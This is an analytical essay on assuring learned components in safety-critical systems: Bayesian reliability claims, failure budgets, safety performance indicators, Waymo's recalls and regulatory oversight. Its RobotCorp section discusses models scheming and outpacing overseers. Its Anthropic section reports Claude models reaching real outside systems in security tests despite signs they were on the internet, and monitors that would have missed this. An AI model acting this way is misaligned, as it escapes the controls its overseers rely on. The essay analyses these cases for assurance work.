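Aircraft meet their target because engineers examine the design until they have good reason to believe that the software contains few or no faults, and then test it. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines the two kinds of evidence. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as 95 per cent confidence that there are no faults. Many probability distributions fit such a partial belief, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

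In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an assessor with 95 per cent prior confidence who sees n failure-free hours can expect another 10n failure-free hours, instead of n. So 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would support 100,000 hours in service.

If the software has a fault, the worst case is one that causes a failure about every 41,000 hours. A 10,000-hour test would miss such a fault more than three times in four, but the fault would probably cause a failure in the next 100,000 hours. Even if all 5 per cent of the doubt falls on this worst case, the chance of 100,000 failure-free hours is about 96 per cent. Without the prior, the formula for equally plausible rates gives a chance of 1 in 11.

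However, fault-free software never fails, so the assessor could have claimed 95 per cent before any testing. In the worst case, the 10,000 hours add little more than one percentage point, so the claim is only as well supported as the prior.

Projects can repeat the process, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type initially needs an adequate claim only for its first year, when few copies are flying. If the year passes without failure, the project adds those hours to its test hours and uses the total to support a claim about the next period. If each stage is ten times as long as all the experience before it, five stages take a project from 10,000 hours to more than a billion. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes rolling out new systems this way, expanding operation only as safe experience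 accumulates.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts it given justified prior confidence, but points out that it exposes early users to more risk. They concede this, but reply that the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage and that later experience reduces it further. They compare this with the British principle that a risk must first be tolerable and then be as low as reasonably practicable.

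The reply works better for the fleet than for the individual passenger. In the example, the worst-case chance of a failure in the first 100,000 hours is 3.6 per cent. That gives the operator a good chance of a year without an accident, but for a passenger it is a bound of nearly 4 failures in 10 million hours, several hundred times the aviation target. The true rate may be far lower, but nobody can show that yet. Someone has to decide whether early passengers may take that risk, and whether people on the ground, who have not agreed to it, may be exposed to it.

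### Where a prior for a learned component could come from

The 95 per cent normally rests on understanding the design, and engineers lack that understanding for a neural network. It is also implausible that a camera network contains no faults, since claiming this would nearly amount to asserting E1, the premise about unseen images in the pedestrian proof. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that automated vehicles have already had fatal software failures, and therefore assumes a failure probability above zero and aims for "safe enough" instead of perfection.

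Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, build their priors on the same assumption. They cite a benchmark in which all 16 of the best pedestrian detectors of their time made errors on six datasets. Their assessor sets a very small lower limit on the failure probability, then states how confident they are that the classifier meets its engineering target. This confidence comes from experts who have considered independent tests, the rigour of the development process, and experience with similar systems.

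Such a prior reduces the testing needed, but the tests remain the main evidence. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that a classifier's failure probability is close to zero needs about 750 failure-free demands, instead of 2,995, to be 95 per cent confident that it is below one in 1,000. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident only that the probability is below one in 2,000, the number rises to about 1,500.

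Some priors also allow a single failure to remove all confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement. Suppose the assessor has set a lower limit only on the total failure probability. The assessor's stated beliefs then leave open the possibility that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly and fails only by allowing dangerous movements. One needless intervention rules out that good monitor, so in the worst case confidence falls to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

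If the log records only that a failure occurred, the calculation can't detect the contradiction, and confidence recovers after a finite number of successes. This gives a more favorable result than a more detailed log would, and Salako and Muhammad call it dangerously optimistic. The assessor can avoid the collapse by justifying a lower limit for each type of error, but that requires separate evidence about each type.

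Doubt about the prior can also swamp the claim itself. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an analysis that concludes that the probability of a mishap is 10⁻⁷ per mission. If the assessor is 90 per cent sure of the analysis, and the probability would be 10⁻² if it were wrong, then the overall figure is

90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Improving the 10⁻⁷ would not help. Strigini suggests looking for a "backup claim" that would hold even if the main one were false. If the backup claim is 10⁻⁴, the total drops to about 10⁻⁵. Even mature industries need such a claim. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) mentions the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

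Guards and project constraints are natural sources of backup claims, because a speed limit or a fence still works when the team is wrong about the network. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from statistics. Useful claims need very strong priors, and engineers can justify stronger ones for a conventional safety subsystem than for the learned system it protects.

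### Adding failures outside the domain

All of these figures apply inside the domain where the evidence came from. The failure rate in service also includes what happens after the system has left that domain without noticing. Let q be the share of operation outside the domain, D the share of exits that the system detects, and p_in and p_out the failure probabilities on each side of the boundary. If the system handles every detected exit safely, the total is

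P = (1 − q) × p_in + q × (1 − D) × p_out

Suppose 1 per cent of operation is outside the domain, the system detects 95 per cent of exits, and the failure probabilities are 0.0001 inside and 0.1 outside. Operation inside the domain contributes 0.000099 to the overall failure probability and missed exits contribute 0.00005, so missed exits account for about a third of the total.

| Case | Failures inside | Failures linked to exits | Total |
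|---|---|---|---|
| System detects 95% of exits | 0.000099 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 |
| System detects 50% of exits | 0.000099 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| 95% detection, component ten times better inside | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| 95% detection, but 1 in 100 detected exits ends in failure | 0.000099 | 0.000145 | 0.00024 |

If 50 per cent of exits are detected, the total is four times as high, and more than 80 per cent of it comes from missed exits. Perfecting the network inside its domain would then reduce the total by less than 20 per cent.

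In the third row, the team would need about 300,000 failure-free demands instead of 30,000 to show a failure probability of 0.00001 inside the domain, and the total would fall by only 60 per cent. A better monitor, or a route on which the system seldom leaves its domain, might take less work. The last row drops the assumption that detected exits are harmless. A fallback that fails once in 100 times adds more to the total failure probability than all the missed exits.

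### A budget for missed stop signs

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of calculation to set the pass mark for a test of a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. The probability that the component misses a sign without giving a warning must be at most 0.002, with 99.99 per cent statistical confidence. If nothing else can go wrong, the component passes with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images of stop signs.

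They then add the complications one at a time. The car might be outside its intended scope, for instance because it has crossed into France or because Germany has changed the design of its signs. They assume that this happens 0.05 per cent of the time and that the component always fails when it does, since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

| What the calculation includes | Highest failure rate the test may support | The same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
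|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Operation outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Detection of some wrong outputs in operation | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Detection of some exits by satellite positioning | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The third row assumes that a runtime check catches 85 of about 200 failures in a test. At 99.99 per cent confidence, Kläs and colleagues can count only 30 per cent of failures as caught, instead of the observed 42.5 per cent. The last row assumes that half of the exits are border crossings and that the car detects 99 per cent of those from its position.

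Labelling errors have the largest effect. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a real miss, so a labelling error rate of 0.1 per cent uses up half the original allowance. With testing alone, the limit drops from 149 misses to 64. A project might do better to pay for a second round of labelling than for another 100,000 images.

Kläs and colleagues recommend using advanced detectors that compare an input with the training data as a last line of defence, but giving them no numerical credit. A team can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms, using its plentiful data from inside the scope. To measure how many out-of-scope inputs it catches, the team would need a representative sample from outside the scope, which does not exist. This is a serious problem for any calculation that assumes 95 per cent detection. The figure is believable for a border that a satellite receiver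 can locate, but there may be no valid way to obtain it for unfamiliar scenes.

### Carrying evidence into a new domain

A team that widens its project's domain would like to reuse its earlier evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how strongly a car's winter driving supports a claim about its failure probability in the same city in summer. The claim is that this probability is below 0.001 per scenario. Their assessor is 80 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 0.0001 per scenario in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter.

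After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, conservative confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent, which about 120 more summer scenarios would also have done. The winter scenarios add so little, and collecting more of them soon stops helping, because the assessor still has a 10 per cent doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. Even this is a favourable case, since it applies evidence from harder conditions to easier ones. A company that tested in summer and wanted to drive in winter could not justify 90 per cent confidence that the seasons are comparable.

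### Building a rate from small regions

A test set samples the domain at scattered points and says little about the inputs between them. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to cover those too. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate the probability of misclassification in each, and weight it by how often inputs fall in that cell during operation:

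λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong, λᵢ is the same probability given that the input falls in cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell.

The method relies on the observation that images of different things are usually some minimum distance apart. If the cells are smaller than that distance, everything in one cell should have the same correct label. The team can then generate many slightly altered inputs in a cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong, without anyone having to label them.

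In a simple example, the inputs are points in a square that belong to one of two classes. Dong and colleagues divide the square into 62,500 cells and estimate that the classifier gets 0.49 per cent of inputs wrong. An unweighted average over the cells gives 0.30 per cent. The first figure is higher because it weights each cell by how often inputs fall in it, and the errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where many inputs fall.

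The classifier's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8 per cent, nearly four times the estimate and far above its upper confidence limit of 0.4899 per cent. One possible reason is that the method takes the classifier's majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so such a cell counts as a success even if the classifier consistently gets it wrong. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions, and those regions matter most for a safety case.

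The approach is harder to apply to photographs, which have far too many possible cells to check. For these, Dong and colleagues compress the images, estimate the operational profile from the compressed versions, and test a random sample of cells. They have tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a small ground robot that reads traffic signs. They list seven assumptions, including that the collected data represent real operation and that the errors in the separate estimates are independent. The resulting estimate is useful for comparing two versions of a network, but a reviewer would have to accept all seven assumptions before treating it as a failure rate.

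### Updating confidence in service

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses the evidence that continually arrives during a system's operation to adjust confidence in individual claims of an assurance case. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against, belief is r / (r + s + 2) and disbelief is s / (r + s + 2). Uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), the same formula as in CUBICS.

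One example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty. Some uncertainty is then added by hand, because the test data may be imperfect.

In operation, a monitor examines the camera frames in groups of ten. A frame counts against the claim if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method first adds each group's evidence to the earlier evidence, so confidence rises slowly when no frames count against the claim. If any do, the method then moves some belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from that group.

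Under ordinary counting, three failed frames added to more than 2,400 earlier observations would lower the success rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Under the new rule, three failures in a group of ten produce a disbelief of 0.25, and confidence in the claim drops at once. In a simulated drive where some cones hid others, belief fell and then slowly recovered.

Herd and Heinemann describe the rule as deliberately non-Bayesian, because they want a prompt response to danger. The number therefore cannot serve as a failure probability. An operator could use it to decide when to slow the vehicles or send engineers to investigate, but could not put it into the sum for failures inside and outside the domain.

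The threshold also allows a network to miss 40 per cent of the cones in every frame without ever failing a frame, so the method's confidence would grow even if the detector had become much worse than in its design-time tests. The monitor gets the true number of cones from the simulator, and a car on the road would need another source for that count.

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) stay closer to ordinary probability. Their model estimates, moment by moment, the chance that a taxiing aircraft with learned perception is within 2 metres of the centreline. They fitted the model to simulator data, so its forecasts depend on how well the simulator matches a real runway.

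### Which risk levels are within reach

Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with a failure rate of roughly 10⁻³, modest assurance with 10⁻⁶, strong with 10⁻⁹, and exceptional with 10⁻¹². The three ways of supporting a safety claim reach different levels on this scale.

| Basis of the claim | Credible level | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the learned component inside its domain | About 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | Independent tests, correct labels, missed exits |
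| An assured guard | 10⁻⁶, and perhaps 10⁻⁹ for a simple hazard | The guard covers only some hazards |
| Proof against a complete specification | The same as for conventional software, up to 10⁻⁹ per hour | Few tasks have such a specification, and it may be wrong |

The levels are judgements, and the first is the most open to dispute. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 100 stop signs a day would meet three million signs in a month, enough in principle to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per sign. But someone would have to establish the right answer for every sign, including those the cars never noticed, and the network would have to miss none. The same fleet would need about 80 years to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

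The level for guards is higher because engineers can understand a simple guard well enough to justify a strong prior. For the survey drone, such a prior lowered the estimated risk of crossing the wall to about one in a million per flight. To reach 10⁻⁹, the company would have to assure the guard, its position source and its brakes as rigorously as flight-control software.

When a proof shows that the system matches its table in every listed state, as with the collision-avoidance safety nets, the network's errors add nothing to the failure rate. The remaining risk comes from the sensors, the hardware and the table, as it would without a network. When a proof covers only some of the conditions, tests of the other conditions limit the failure rate that the evidence can support. For ScenicProver's braking car, that limit was a failure in about 1 scene in 18.

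A project can also accept a weaker claim about a component's failure rate if it relies on that component less often, as with the shuttle that had its permanent stop signs on a map. But a camera network that has to find every pedestrian on a city street is needed all day, and none of these methods can yet support a failure rate for it anywhere near the aviation target.

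## Do the limits hold once a system is in service?

A failure rate that a project claims within a limit applies only while the system stays within that limit. The engineers who write the limit into the assurance case often have little influence over the system once it is in service. Customers ask for more routes, developers replace the software, and the people who remember why the limit was set move to other jobs.

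### Machines, procedures and contracts

The survey company could enforce a limit on its drone in three ways. It could build the limit into the machine, as with the guard that overrides the network near the boundary of V. It could write a procedure, such as a rule that the pilot checks the forecast and does not take off if the predicted wind speed exceeds 8 m/s. If it leases the drone to another firm, it could put the limit in the contract, for example by forbidding flights over public footpaths.

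A machine applies its limit on every flight, but only to things it can measure and only as someone has configured it. If a technician loads last year's map, the guard will enforce the wrong boundary. The safest limits of this kind need very little measurement. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the examples of a cap on a numerical output, a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow rate, and a robot in an enclosed space. Where a limit is hard to measure, Adelard suggests changing the surroundings. For example, a program may be unable to determine whether an image meets the lighting conditions for a camera network, but the operator can install lamps and a light meter.

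Procedures fail when people are in a hurry or have got used to the system working. The Uber operator was meant to be a procedural safeguard but was streaming a television show. Adelard notes that operators who have seen a system do well on easy cases may trust it on hard ones, and that operators who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real one. A company that bought the system so that it could employ fewer or less skilled staff may also have lost the people who would have noticed a mistake.

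A company that relies on a contract doesn't see it being breached, because the breach happens in another organisation. The survey company may learn about the footpath only after an accident. It can then sue, but the contract didn't keep the drone away from walkers.

### Measuring whether a claim still holds

A company can learn that a limit is failing before anyone gets hurt if it measures the supporting claims in its safety case. A critical claim about a self-driving car might be that it will not hit pedestrians. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a supporting claim is that the car stays at least one metre from pedestrians. If the car passes someone at 80 cm, the supporting claim was false on that occasion, even though nobody was injured.

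A measure of such violations is called a safety performance indicator (SPI). Bloomfield and Rushby cite Johansson and Koopman's definition of an SPI as a metric, supported by data, that sets a threshold on the validity of a claim in the assurance case. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for SPIs.

Suppose a case assumes that a car breaks the one-metre rule at most once in 10,000 passes. If each car passes 2,000 pedestrians a day, a fleet of 500 should produce no more than about 100 violations a day, or one per car every five days. If a single car has 12 violations in a day, it may have a dirty or faulty sensor, and the company can take it off the road. If the fleet has 300, spread evenly, the fault is more likely to be in the software or in the case itself. (The figures are invented, but Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction between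 one car and the whole fleet.)

Assurance 2.0 demands that a finished case be indefeasible, but Bloomfield and Rushby say this applies to the critical claims. SPIs track lesser claims, so a company can allow that these might turn out to be false and still meet the demand. If violations of the buffer start to cast doubt on the claim about collisions, the case was deficient and the company has to revise it.

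A more practical problem is that the car measures the buffer with its own perception. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car may pass at 30 cm and record no violation. A fleet's SPI could therefore improve while its perception gets worse. The company needs at least a sample of measurements from another source, such as a separate sensor or people who review recordings.

### Waymo's freeway limits

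Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in US cities, changed its limits several times in 2026. Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The accounts of the first two recalls therefore come from Waymo itself, but the company was legally required to provide them.

In the first case, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. It had recognised the hazard, at least in part, but responded wrongly. The same day, Waymo changed the approved scope of operation for all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to avoid times and places with a higher risk of flooding on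 faster roads. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

The second case concerned closed freeway lanes, and it took longer to deal with. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had put operational improvements in place |
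| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, until it had found and addressed the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the evidence | Decided on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | | Updated the software on all the cars, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |

Waymo gives two possible causes for the May events. The software may not have recognised the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause is a problem for any limit that a planner weighs against other aims, because those aims will sometimes outweigh the limit and the car will drive through a row of cones. An absolute ban on driving through cones would also cause problems, because a police officer may wave traffic through them.

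The April closures were also planned and listed in advance, so Waymo could in principle have removed those ramps from its cars' maps without relying on the cameras to read a sign. The June remedy included operational changes of this type, as well as better recognition, lower speeds near possible construction and more scope for remote staff to help. A list of closures would also be a good independent check for an SPI, since the company could compare it with where its cars had driven.

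Despite the June remedy, California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and the company announced two more recalls within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One again concerned cars that enter closed freeway lanes. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals at junctions where a person directs traffic (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

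The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said three Waymo robotaxis had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo described the recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety and said nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes.

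Waymo's published research found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than with human drivers. Waymo's statement is compatible with the state's concern, because a company can have a good crash record and still break one of its own limits, particularly one that concerns something rare. An operator that tracked only crashes would not have detected the problem on those Phoenix ramps until a car hit a road worker.

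### Who checks

In April, May and June, Waymo's own committees decided when to restrict freeway driving and when to resume it. In November, a regulator intervened. How such decisions are divided between company and regulator varies by sector.

| Sector | Who has to keep the system inside its limits | Who checks in service |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles, Great Britain (draft) | The regulated company behind the vehicle | The Secretary of State for Transport and an in-use regulator |
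| Automated vehicles, China (planned for July 2027) | The manufacturer | The authorities, through mandatory monitoring reports |
| Nuclear power, UK | The site operator | The Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| Medical devices, US | The manufacturer, though doctors choose how to use the device | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under Principle 9 of the draft, vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for, and they must recognise those limits and have a strategy for when they might exceed them. Two other principles cover roadworks and instructions from the emergency services, so a fleet with Waymo's problems would have struggled to meet three of the ten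 principles.

The government would use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle, and then to assess the whole fleet in a published annual report. The draft sets the standard at a "careful and competent" human driver, without a numerical target. The department argues that early fleets will be too small to show statistically whether they have met one, and that crash figures arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise. Both points are sound, given how many miles it takes to demonstrate a low rate of fatal crashes. But without numbers, a company and a regulator can disagree about whether three wrong turns into roadworks breach the standard or are bad luck. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology association, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.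 SPIs could supply some of these, because near misses are common enough to count. The government expects the full framework to be in place by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

China plans to introduce safety requirements for automated driving systems in July 2027. Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, described them in 新浪汽车's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), an interview on the Sina news portal. Manufacturers will be legally required to monitor and report on vehicles after sale, and will remain responsible throughout a vehicle's life. Li expects regulators to ask each company why its system is safe inside its operational design domain, what the argument depends on, and which risks remain, instead of working through checklists. Manufacturers can report only what they detect, so the problem of the unseen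 pedestrian applies here as well.

Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone in the nuclear industry could build enough confidence in an AI component alone, so the operator's justification has to cover the wider system. It distinguishes four levels of autonomy (information, advice, limited control and full autonomy) and advises developing assurance methods for the first three before attempting the fourth. Unless there are big advances in assurance, it expects full autonomy only where every possible behaviour is demonstrably safe, either because the use has no bearing on safety or because something external bounds the system.

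Adelard is also strict about change. An engineer who fixes a fault in conventional software can usually show that the fix has not affected unrelated parts. Retraining a network changes its behaviour unpredictably, so the operator has to repeat much more of the testing and perhaps the hazard analysis too. The system can also leave its tested conditions without being changed, for example when a slowly deteriorating sensor alters the mix of inputs. Adelard would therefore include the expected distribution of inputs, as well as their limits, in the description of the operating environment.

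For a medical device, the main limit is the intended use, such as finding wrist fractures in X-rays of adults. In the United States, the manufacturer may market the device only for the uses that the FDA has cleared or approved, but a doctor may lawfully use it on a child. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the software changes it expects to make and how it will test them and assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The changes generally have to stay within the intended use, so a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner but would not normally extend the device to children.

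This is the clearest of the four arrangements about who may change what. It suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee, but a taxi company that has just discovered its cars misreading traffic cones in a new way would have had no plan for it.

### General-purpose models with one job

So far, the learned component has had one task because its developers trained it for it. Many projects now start with a large language model that another company trained for general use, and limit it to a single function.

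The limit makes hazard analysis possible. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when a system has a specific function, engineers can work out its hazards from that function and where people will use it. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider everything anyone might ask it to do, in every setting. If a hospital uses a model only to answer nurses' questions about drug doses, a team can list what might go wrong, such as an incorrect dose, a confusion between two drugs with similar names, or an answer from an outdated guideline. The team can then decide what to do about each hazard.

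The list is complete only if the model cannot do other things. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a medical advice system has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons and "should be unable" to do so. An instruction in the prompt to answer only medical questions does not achieve this, because it is like a procedure that the model may not follow. The model still has whatever it learned in training, and a user could disguise a question about a nerve agent as one about treating a poisoned patient.

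To enforce the scope limit, the hospital has to restrict the model's inputs and outputs. It could replace the free-text box with menus for the drug, the patient's weight and the condition, and accept only a number and a unit as the answer. Conventional software could then reject any dose outside the range in the hospital's drug formulary. This system would be much less useful than a chatbot, and the nurses may well ask for the text box back. If the hospital agrees, it will need to revise the hazard analysis.

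An agent that can run commands is harder to restrict, because the tools it needs for its intended function also let it do many other things. A coding agent needs to read files, run programs and submit changes. With those permissions it can also delete files or look for passwords, even though neither is part of its intended function.

### The RobotCorp case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through an example of such an agent. For 12 weeks, a team of four played safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software faster. The team considered both mistakes by the model and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its users do not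 share.

At first, RobotCorp was deciding whether to deploy the model for general use in the company. Google DeepMind had published a safety case on scheming for this model, and the team hoped to reuse it, much as an engineer reuses a manufacturer's case for a valve. The case did not transfer well because its claim was about deployment inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight of the model's work, which RobotCorp could not buy. The harm thresholds also differed. Barrett and colleagues take the published case to concern harms above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million.

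The team then narrowed the scope to one coding agent for the product development team. It drew the system boundary around the model, its permissions, the monitoring of its code, and features of the robots that would limit the damage if bad code got through. This made a safety case conceivable but did not complete it. The top-level claim is valid for three months. If the supplier replaces Gemini 2.5 with a newer version during that time, the agent cannot merge code until RobotCorp has validated the new version.

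The case still has open defeaters, some of which concern the limits themselves. RobotCorp restricts use of the agent by its safety and cybersecurity teams, presumably so that the people who check the agent do not depend on it. Barrett and colleagues note that disallowed use might go undetected. They rate this doubt as moderate and suggest that monitoring might resolve it. There is fairly strong reason to take the doubt seriously, since an engineer with access to the agent may be tempted to use it to meet a deadline. Another defeater, which they rate as high, is that the agent might act faster than its overseers can respond. Withdrawing the agent's permissions also does not affect code already in robots that RobotCorp has shipped.

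The team eventually changed the decision too. RobotCorp would hold off on deploying the agent and decide whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. The exercise shows how much a customer has to construct for itself when the supplier provides no usable assurance case, but it was a role-play with little real evidence, so it cannot show that the controls would work. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply what railway suppliers call safety application conditions, which state the assumptions behind a claim about a component and what the buyer must do to make them true.

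### Tests without the assumed isolation

Developers of these models also rely on constraints, particularly when they test dangerous abilities. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. The same outside partner had built all of the environments.

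All three kinds of enforcement were weak at once. The network was open, so there was no machine limit. The sentence in the prompt described the isolation but did not create it, and none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic also depended on another organisation to build the environments as agreed. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that accompany the released versions, so safety depended heavily on the isolation. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated.

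The false assumption also lasted a long time. Anthropic did not discover one incident from January 2026 until August, because its first search had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each test would have been a simple way to check the claim that the arrangement depended on.

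Anthropic places some of the blame on the models as well as the network. It judges that the models disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet, and that a model should behave well even when other protections fail. In an assurance case, however, good behavior by the model is a claim about the learned component, and the isolation was meant to make relying on that claim unnecessary.

Anthropic has since hardened its environments, added monitoring and set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without those safeguards. It also tested new monitors on the old transcripts. One set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. An action guard that relies on the main system's representation of the road has the same weakness.

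### Widening the limits

Companies usually plan to start with narrow limits and extend them as evidence accumulates, and there are good reasons to do so. Nobody can learn how a driverless car copes with freeway construction without eventually sending one onto a freeway. A small first step exposes few people, and the company can reverse it. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the May events, whereas a manufacturer of ordinary cars could not restrict where its customers drive. Delay also leads to avoidable crashes if the driverless cars do crash less often than human drivers. The statistics of bootstrapping also support gradual expansion, provided that the initial confidence is justified.

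Each step depends on evidence from the one before, which may have little bearing on the new conditions. Years of driving on city streets include few lane closures at 65 mph. A software update makes the earlier evidence even less relevant. Waymo began to resume freeway driving nine days after it started to install the June software, too soon to have gathered much, if any, evidence from driverless freeway trips with that version. It may have had good evidence from simulation and supervised driving, but by November it was again recalling the fleet over closed lanes.

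Direct evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose a fleet meets 100 separate freeway closures a week. Four weeks without an error would support, at 95 per cent confidence, a claim that the cars enter fewer than about 1 closure in 130, which might be a clear improvement on the old software. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take almost six years without an error or an update.

No company will wait six years, so the decision to widen a limit will nearly always come before the direct evidence is available. The decision is easier to defend if other safeguards compensate for the missing evidence. A company could first drive the new roads with a trained person at the wheel, then go driverless only on nights when the road authority lists no closures on the route. Before each expansion, it could also publish the SPI threshold at which it will reverse that expansion, since a company that sets the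 threshold after the first violation will be tempted to set it just above the observed value. Somebody other than the manager of the expansion should decide whether the fleet has reached the threshold.

RobotCorp's three-month claim suggests another safeguard, which is to let permissions expire so that the people who want to keep them have to produce the evidence. Under most arrangements, a permission continues until somebody makes the case for withdrawing it. With an expiry date, Waymo would have to stop freeway driving on a fixed day unless the record of closures and routes since the last renewal was good enough to continue.
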